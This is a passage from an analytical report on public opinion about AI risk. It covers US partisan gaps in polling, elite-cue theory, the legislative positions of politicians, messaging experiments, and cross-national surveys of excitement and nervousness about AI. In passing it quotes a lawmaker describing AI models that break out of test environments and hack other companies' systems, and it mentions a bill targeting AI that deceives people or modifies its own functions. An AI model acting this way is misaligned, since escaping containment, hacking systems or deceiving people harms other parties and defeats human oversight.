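| September 24–28, 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |

### Why a Wisconsin survey found no gap

A report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison seems to contradict all this. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue". They asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents thought it at least somewhat risky. The parties were level on benefits too, with about three-quarters of each expecting at least some. (The report's summary prints 84% for Republicans on benefits, but its own table adds up to 76%.)

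The parties may have looked similar because the answer was too easy to give. When 85% of people see at least some risk, the parties have little room to differ, except in how strongly people feel. Results from the Annenberg panel partly support this explanation. Across the six areas of life that its researchers asked about in the summer, Democrats were on average 11 or 12 points more likely than Republicans to answer "very negative", but only about 1 point more likely to answer "somewhat negative". On privacy, for example, 49% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans expected a very negative impact, while 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans expected a somewhat negative one.

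So party gaps in general sentiment appear mainly in the strongest answer, but this doesn't explain the difference between Wisconsin and the September polls. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of one party and 47% of the other chose one of the two strongest answers on their five-point scale.

A rough calculation shows how much a lenient answer could hide. Suppose that worry in each party follows a bell curve of the same width, with the Democratic curve sitting somewhat higher. If 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans are above the cut-off for "very serious", the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

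z(0.53) − z(0.29) = 0.08 − (−0.55) = 0.63

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the population below it. Now take an easier cut-off that 85% of Democrats pass. The share of Republicans who pass it should be

Φ(z(0.85) − 0.63) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 66%

where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. Eom and colleagues found 84%. A gap as wide as the one in the Economist/YouGov poll would have shown up as 19 points even on their easiest answer, and they found 1. The AP-NORC poll points the same way, because "too quickly" is one of three plain options with no stronger version, and the gap was still 22 points.

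Sampling methods don't explain why some surveys found a party gap and others didn't, either. Eom and colleagues used a commercial online sample and found the parties about equal, while YouGov used its own online volunteers and found a wide gap. Among probability-based panels, Pew's showed the parties about equal in 2025, and AP-NORC's showed them 22 points apart in 2026. YouGov counts people who lean toward a party as independents, which probably widens its gap a little but is unlikely to account for most of the 24 points.

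Interview dates explain the differences between the surveys better. The Wisconsin report came out in June 2026, but its interviews took place from October 7 to 16, 2025, only four months after Pew found a tie and nearly a year before the September polls. When ordered by interview date, the surveys show a fairly consistent pattern, with the parties level through 2025, mostly modest gaps in the first half of 2026, and wide gaps in September. In October 2025, more Democrats than Republicans even supported federal funding for AI research, by 54% to 45%, though Democrats tend to favor federal research spending in general.

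The party gaps are hard to compare over time because the questions change along with the dates. In July, the party gap in the Annenberg panel was 5 points on whether AI's impact would be negative and only 3 points on whether it would be *very* negative. Two months later the gaps were above 20 points, but the questions were whether the risks were serious and whether development was too fast. Someone can expect AI's good and bad effects to balance out and still call the risks very serious.

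Answers to the question about speed can also reflect views on policy. In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A Republican who worries about AI but worries more about losing to China might say the pace is about right.

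Opinion probably did change over the summer. YouGov's unchanged question on extinction also showed a wide gap between liberals and conservatives that September. But a real widening from 5 points to more than 20 in two months would be much faster than anything in Pew's series, and some of the apparent jump is surely due to wording.

### Support for regulation

The widest party gap in the Annenberg panel was over whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the other answers suggest that few Republicans want AI left alone. In the summer, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the government had done too much. The whole difference came from Republicans being more likely to be satisfied with the amount of regulation so far (31%, compared with 12% of Democrats).

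To answer this question, people have to judge what the government has done, and in 2026 Donald Trump led the federal government. A Republican who wants strict rules for AI but likes the president might well answer "about the right amount". When pollsters ask about particular rules instead of the government's record, the gap between the parties nearly disappears. In AIPI's June poll of likely voters, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). Among Democrats, 88% supported a guaranteed off switch and 87% wanted Congress to address the loss of control over AI, compared with 83% and 82% of Republicans.

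AIPI's statements encourage respondents to agree, but party gaps are also small on some questions that make them choose between options. In May, Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

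AP-NORC asked adults how important several goals were for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Labow reports similar shares in both parties, although the parties differed by 22 points on the speed of development in the same sample. Of the questions in the general surveys, this one is the most closely related to catastrophe, but it measures people's priorities rather than what they expect to happen.

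Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey in which more Republican voters wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even when the pollster said regulation might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were, though.

The party gap widens again when a question involves an issue the parties already disagreed about. In the May poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. AP-NORC's respondents divided by party over limiting environmental harm and over competing with other countries. These results could have been predicted from the parties' views on climate change and foreign alliances.

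### Trust in government and companies

Trust in the government to regulate AI has shifted more than worry about AI or support for regulation. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, Pew asked how confident people were that the government could regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The Democratic share was 16 points below the Republican share in 2024 and 13 points above it in 2026, a swing of 29 points and twice the movement in Pew's series on concern.

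One would expect this swing if people were judging whoever held the White House. An earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, helps to separate that explanation from dislike of regulation. Anderson and Bishop report that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Democrats still had faith in regulation but doubted the people who would be doing it in the United States.

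A partisan gap also opened in confidence in companies, even though elections don't change who controls them. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. These shifts canceled out, so the national figure was 59% both times. Pew's result agrees with the Harris Poll's company scores and is stronger evidence, because Pew asked a random sample about companies in general rather than particular brands.

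Trust in companies polarized in the strict sense, as the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. The gap in trust in the government reversed but stayed about the same size. Neither shift directly measures how worried people are about AI. A Democrat and a Republican could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree on whether the current government will deal with it. But distrust can easily affect other answers, especially to a question like "has the government done too little?"

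Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but that apparently did little to increase trust in the Democrats. When Fox News offered only the two parties in April, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% chose the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

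The Annenberg researchers also asked in the spring how Kamala Harris would have handled issues compared with Trump. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same on AI regulation, and that the parties were closer on AI than on several other issues. Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania professor, sees an opening for whichever party can persuade the public that its approach is right.

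## Party leaders' positions and experiments on what changes opinion

Few people have time to work out for themselves how dangerous AI is, so many probably adopt the view of politicians they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure from which supporters learn their side's position. In the elite-cue account of public opinion, supporters of different parties come to disagree because their leaders take opposing positions and they follow. The usual source for this account is the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*.

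### How an issue becomes partisan

In Zaller's model, a message changes people's minds only if they receive it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than those who don't. People tend to reject messages that clash with their values or loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and a party label or a leader's name helps them notice. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

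Suppose leading Democrats warn that AI could escape human control and leading Republicans dismiss the warning. To invent some numbers, say that 80% of attentive people and 20% of inattentive people hear it, and that 60% of Democrats who hear it accept it, compared with 10% of Republicans. The share of a group that takes the warning on board is the share that hears it times the share of hearers who accept it:

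- Attentive people: 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of Democrats and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of Republicans, a gap of 40 points.
- Inattentive people: 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of Democrats and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of Republicans, a gap of 10 points.

If leaders of both parties gave the warning, 60% of the people in each party who heard it might accept it. Concern would then rise, mostly among attentive people, with no gap between the parties.

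In this model, when party leaders divide over an issue, supporters who follow politics closely hear about it and divide first. Other voters follow later, if the argument becomes prominent enough to reach them. If the model applies to AI, the party gap should open after leaders take sides and be widest among people who follow politics closely. It should also be widest on the questions leaders disagree about. If they argue about slowing AI down, voters should divide over that more than over whether AI is dangerous.

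Public opinion on AI catastrophe seems open to influence from party cues. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, note that international issues are especially open to such cues because they are far from most voters' everyday concerns. Human extinction is even further from those concerns. Cues also seem to matter more when the parties are far apart. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* describes two survey experiments, on oil drilling and immigration, in which polarization increased the influence of party endorsements and reduced that of factual information. It also made people more confident in the opinions they formed. But when researchers use real news articles instead of invented ones, party labels usually have only modest effects.

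Voters can also influence politicians. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which people's beliefs about AI and jobs already lined up with their broader politics. For example, people who were optimistic about AI favored government help with retraining and education. On this account, voters divide over AI according to opinions they already hold about markets and government, and leaders then adopt positions their supporters like. Polls taken after voters have divided and leaders have adopted positions can't show which happened first.

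### The comparison with climate change

Global warming wasn't always a partisan issue in the United States. When George H. W. Bush, a Republican, ran for president in 1988, he promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

Party leaders then moved apart. The Clinton administration backed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, at the end of 1997, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. In *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap tracked answers to Gallup's question over the next decade. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had begun. By 2010, the figures were 70% and 29%, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. Two-thirds of that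 growth came from Republicans becoming less convinced.

McCright and Dunlap also found that Democrats who were better educated, or who said they understood the issue well, were more worried than other Democrats. Among Republicans that relationship was weaker or reversed. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts, because better-informed people hear more of what their own leaders say.

The climate case suggests that a fight over AI policy can spread to beliefs about AI's danger. Much of the early argument between leaders was over a treaty, although some politicians and industry groups also disputed the science, yet the gap grew on a question of fact. The climate gap widened by only about 3 points a year, so a jump of nearly 20 points in one summer, as some AI polls seem to show, would be extraordinarily fast.

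It is only one case, though, and researchers chose to study it because the parties polarized. Many issues on which leaders disagree never become as divisive.

### Where leaders stood in late 2026

President Trump has given Republicans a clear cue against slowing AI development. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called its development a race with China (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). In early October, The Star reported that he had rejected proposals to cooperate with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

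Trump's cue about danger is less clear. On the day he promised not to stifle AI, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The call for companies to police themselves implies that AI carries some risk, so a loyal Republican could oppose any slowdown and still believe that AI might escape human control.

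The business leaders around Trump also disagree about the risks of AI. At the White House lunch that day, Trump sat between Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Rugaber and colleagues report that Huang had played down fears of runaway AI, while Musk had called for letting safety measures catch up. Republicans who admire successful businessmen were hearing both views.

The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On September 23, they unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, as well as systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. It would also halt development of advanced AI until a new federal department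 had written safety rules. Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

Sanders and Casar speak for progressives more than for Democrats as a whole. Representative Ro Khanna, another prominent Democrat, responded that week by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much smaller step than a ban. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants action on superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but asked for a "more measured approach".

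A milder proposal, the SAFE AI Act, has some support from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of it on November 19. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety plans and incident reports from companies building the most advanced AI, with fines for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs and Maloy emphasized different things in promoting it. Jacobs talked about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", while Maloy said companies should show "they've done their homework" and stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards.

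Only one Republican joined this effort, but it wasn't the first bipartisan one of the year. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted legislation that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing their own bill.

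### Splits inside each party

Republicans openly disagree over preemption, meaning federal action to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Trump backed a new attempt that November, though several Republican governors opposed it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Backs Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). He then signed an executive order on the subject.

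The dissenters include some of the party's best-known conservatives. Politico reported in May 2026, in a story carried by WIOD, that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. It also reported that the White House had told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, usually a Trump ally, told the news site NOTUS that he didn't support a blanket federal moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further, saying that AI works "against the working man".

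Some of this hostility has little to do with catastrophe. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank, says that some Republicans are still angry at technology companies for removing Trump from their platforms, and that others doubt innovation does much good. People with these motives might support strict rules for AI companies without thinking that AI could end humanity.

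Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's order on state laws "clarified the ideological alignments" around AI. The order did clarify the White House's position, but it also set Trump against governors and members of Congress in his own party, so Republican voters were still getting conflicting cues about regulation.

Democrats disagree over how strictly to regulate AI. Progressives want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, while Khanna, Jacobs and Beyer want enforceable standards. Few Democrats seem to share Trump's view that companies can mostly police themselves. In late 2026, the parties therefore differ most clearly on whether to slow AI down. They differ less clearly on safety rules, and neither has a settled position on the danger itself.

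Polls partly fit this picture. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too quickly but about level on the importance of keeping it under human control. Voters following their leaders could produce this pattern, but so could Republican voters disliking government interference and their leaders taking positions to match.

Conservatives fit the account less well. Their concern about extinction in YouGov's series hardly changed between 2023 and September 2026, even though Trump spent much of that time promoting AI. The increase came from liberals. Liberals probably follow politics more closely than other Democrats, so the early rise in their concern is consistent with Zaller's model, but they may also have been reacting to news about AI agents. A better test would compare concern about extinction among members of each party who follow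 politics more and less closely.

### How AI became partisan among officials

Zaller's model starts with leaders who are already divided, so it doesn't explain why they divide. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines that earlier stage in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and did case studies of how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so much of the argument depends on the case studies.

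Jacobson and colleagues found broad support for AI laws in both parties, largely because AI was not yet identified with either one. Supporters of a bill could describe the problem in neutral terms, bring in academics whom both parties trusted, and attach the bill to a policy area that drew little attention. The researchers think these opportunities later shrank because AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbying became better organized, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

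This helps explain why party gaps on AI are widest on jobs and the environment. Neither party is clearly associated with the issue of extinction, so concern about it may stay bipartisan for longer. But a bill to prevent extinction has to use some policy tool, and a new federal department or a product ban will remind many Republicans of policies they already oppose.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were already less supportive than Democratic officials of regulating AI in general. They were also less supportive of particular measures such as bias audits for hiring and taxes on companies' use of robots.

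### Experiments with messages about AI

A poll can show that two things changed together, but to show that one caused the other, researchers have to choose at random who sees a message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest such experiments on AI danger, which tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI is already causing.

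The researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

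Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's 4-point range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which a proportional shift would have been about 0.56 points, but Hoes and Gilardi found only 0.31. After they corrected for the number of tests, that result could easily have been chance. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would come out positive even if nothing had any effect.

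The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

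News stories can raise fear of catastrophe, but a single exposure raises it only a little. The effects were measured right after reading and would probably fade, but people outside an experiment may see hundreds of such stories. The published results are averages for all participants and don't compare Democrats with Republicans. Since the samples were balanced by ideology and the data are public, someone could check whether the same headlines affect both groups equally.

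*From Catastrophic to Concrete* investigated which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans saw messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, so on average people saw each message three or four times.

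Jobs ranked first of the six themes and existential risk ranked last. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those weapons could also cause a catastrophe, so some Republicans may respond to extreme danger from AI when it comes from terrorists or hostile states instead of from the AI itself.

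This method ranks messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. It also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes from people at campaigning and policy organizations who argue for talking about everyday harms, and the test supports that advice for petitions. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that warnings about extinction do worry people slightly, and this test doesn't show otherwise.

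A longer and more personal argument may have a bigger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University about the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour.

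The 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median's larger rise, from 50% to 70%, was a move of only one answer option, because people chose from broad ranges.

Opinions changed most among people who knew little about the subject. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about it and fell by 4 among the 10 who called themselves experts. Zaller's model would predict something like this. Everybody in the room received the message, so attention made no difference, and the people with the fewest existing opinions had the least to weigh against it.

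The study had no control group, and the attendees had chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, their average estimate was already three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although those researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Some attendees may have given higher answers after the talk because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who expected them to. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about party, so the result provides little evidence about polarization.

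Messages can also make people less keen on regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), positive information about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. If the elite-cue account is right, the same information would have had a bigger effect on Republicans if it had come from Trump.

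### Experiments with parties and leaders

Toscano and Stone (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing party cues. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, published it in January as *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, the researchers described a candidate for Congress, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position would make respondents more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

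Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws lost support, including among Republican-leaning voters. This fits poorly with a simple version of the elite-cue account, because Trump himself supported blocking those laws. But Toscano and Stone warn that people aren't good at predicting their own votes. They also measured what voters thought of candidates, not whether a candidate's position changed what voters thought of AI.

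The same survey came close to testing that too. It included statements about AI by Hawley, Pope Leo XIV, Sam Altman and two prominent supporters of the industry, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent of voters agreed with the Pope's call for moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Hawley's attack on AI. If a random half of the respondents had seen the names, the difference between the halves would have shown how much each speaker's identity affected agreement.

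Two other studies also don't show whether party leaders' positions change opinion about the dangers of AI. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, told 747 Democrats that a bill to block state AI laws came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, and about 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Nobody got the same question without Trump's name, so the effect of naming him is unknown. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which people learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and then answered questions about regulating AI and halting its development. The party labels identified who had misused AI, not who held a particular position on how dangerous it is.

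No published experiment appears to have attached a party label or a leader's name to a claim about AI catastrophe and measured whether people's own views changed. The causal claim in the elite-cue account is therefore untested for AI, however well the account fits the timing of the polls.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers would show Democrats and Republicans the same warning, with a leader's name for a random half of each party and no name for the rest, and see whether the party gap was wider with the name. That requires four groups. With n people in each and opinion near an even split, the margin of error on the change in the gap is

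1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1.96 / √n

Measuring the change to within 5 points would require about 1,540 people in each group, or a little over 6,100 in total, before including independents or allowing for weighting. Toscano and Stone's survey was about that size.

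## Multinational surveys of excitement and nervousness about AI

Countries differ by much more than Democrats and Republicans, whose widest gaps in 2026 were a little over 20 points. In the AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services excited them, compared with 29% of Britons.

Ipsos, Pew and Morning Consult have each asked people in dozens of countries the same question about AI, and their results are the main evidence for the claim that worry about AI is characteristic of Western or English-speaking countries. All three pollsters measure general sentiment, so a respondent who is nervous about AI may be thinking of their job rather than human extinction.

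### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Respondents said whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them excited and, in a separate item, nervous. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) and *The British reserve* (2026) discuss the results for Asia and Britain.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
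| China | 83% | 40% | +43 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | +18 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | −4 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | −33 |
| Average of all 32 countries | 51% | 50% | +1 |

Headlines use figures like those in the last column, but they obscure large differences between countries. India, Thailand and Japan all score +16, but the Indian and Thai publics feel both strong excitement and strong nervousness about AI, while the Japanese public feels little of either. In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both statements. In Japan they add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. The same is true of Germany.

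If excitement and nervousness were opposite ends of one scale, the most excited countries would be the least nervous, and the correlation between the two columns would be close to −1. Across these eleven countries it is about −0.2, so knowing how excited a country is tells you almost nothing about how nervous it is. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, likewise found that the two feelings did "not align closely" in the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in 2025. (Acquiescence may account for some of the double agreement in India and Thailand.)

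Ipsos also asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and the answers closely follow excitement. The share who agreed was 85% in China, 80% in India, 50% in Japan, 38% in the United States and Britain, and 37% in Germany. In each of these countries, the share who agreed was within 9 points of the share who were excited. Nervousness seems to matter much less. Americans were 23 points more nervous than Germans but about equally likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

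Pollsters often compare the Anglosphere, the group of mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand), with other countries. In the four Anglosphere countries in the table, between 62% and 67% of people were nervous and no more than 40% were excited. Germans are about as unexcited as Americans or Australians, but far fewer are nervous, and much of continental Europe resembles Germany in this. Indians and Thais are about as nervous as Britons, but more than twice as many are excited.

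People outside the West also worry about AI. On the one item that asks about nervousness directly, 63% of people in India and 62% in Britain said they were nervous. The Anglosphere is unusual because so few people there are excited about AI as well as nervous.

Even in countries where excitement about AI is high, many people don't always trust it. In China, 79% said they use AI tools despite not always trusting them, as did 76% in Indonesia. The average across the 32 countries was 63%. In Britain it was 50%, partly because fewer Britons use the tools.

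### Changes since 2022

Average nervousness across countries rose from 39% in Ipsos's 2022 survey to 52% in 2023. It has changed little since, at 50% in 2024, 52% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Small yearly changes in the set of countries can shift the average by a point or two, but they are very unlikely to have caused a 13-point jump. In YouGov's US polls, concern about AI causing human extinction also didn't rise steadily.

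Excitement fell only slightly over the same period, from 54% in 2023 to 51% in 2026. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. People became both more nervous about AI and more likely to think it was worth having, which suggests that the two views are not opposites.

Individual countries have moved much more than the average. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country surveyed, while excitement there rose by 2 points. In Britain, excitement fell by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, and the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

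### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Pew asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) uses the same wording as Pew's American series. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and added its American results from June. The interviews in those 24 countries were by phone in richer countries and mostly face to face in poorer ones. Unlike Ipsos, which surveys people online, Pew also reached people who seldom or never use the internet.

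In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy (50%), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). It was lowest in South Korea (16%), India (19%) and Israel (21%).

Pew's results support only a weaker version of the Anglosphere pattern. On average, 46% of people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia were mainly concerned, compared with 37% in the nine continental European countries. The 9-point gap is modest, and there are many exceptions. Italians and Greeks were about as concerned as Americans and Australians. Britain, at 39%, was level with Spain and Argentina. Brazil, which is neither rich nor English-speaking, was among the most concerned countries in the survey.

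The two groups were even closer on excitement, with an average of 11% mainly excited in the four English-speaking countries and 16% in continental Europe. Ipsos also found that continental Europeans were calmer about AI than English speakers but not much more excited about it.

Missing answers distort some of these comparisons. In India, 26% of people gave no answer, as did 20% each in Nigeria and Turkey and 16% in Israel, compared with 1% in the United States. Many who didn't answer had probably never thought about AI, since 35% of Indians had heard nothing at all about it. If we count only those who answered, the share of Indians who were mainly concerned rises from 19% to 26%, close to the shares in Japan and Germany.

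India also shows how much the form of a question matters. In the Ipsos survey 79% of Indians were excited, while in Pew's only 16% were *mainly* excited. Some of that difference comes from Ipsos reaching a more connected public, and some from the question. At least 42% of Ipsos's Indian respondents were both excited and nervous, and such people would naturally choose Pew's middle option, "equally". A Japanese person with no strong feelings would probably choose it too. Pew's "equally" group therefore combines people with strong feelings about AI and people with hardly any.

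Age gaps within a country can be larger than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35, a gap of 41 points. Young Greeks were about as concerned as South Koreans overall. In the United States, the age gap was only 7 points, so Americans stand out partly because young Americans are unusually worried.

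### Two surveys with opposite headlines

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, less than a week apart, and the two seemed to contradict each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described Pew's results as a mix of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported for Gallup that optimism outweighed concern, although Western countries had high levels of worry. According to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), more adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

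In most countries Pew surveyed, concerned people outnumbered excited ones. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the survey, lists only Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh as exceptions. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%).

The two surveys covered different lists of countries, but the wording is probably the main reason for the contrast. "Excited" is a much stronger word than "concerned", so someone who finds AI useful but thinks it needs watching could easily tell Gallup their feelings are positive and tell Pew they are more concerned than excited.

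Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive answers about AI in all five. In much of the world, by contrast, changing the question can change whether the public appears positive or negative. Roser also notes that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's latest American survey, 37% did so and only 9% were mainly excited.

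### Trust in ChatGPT

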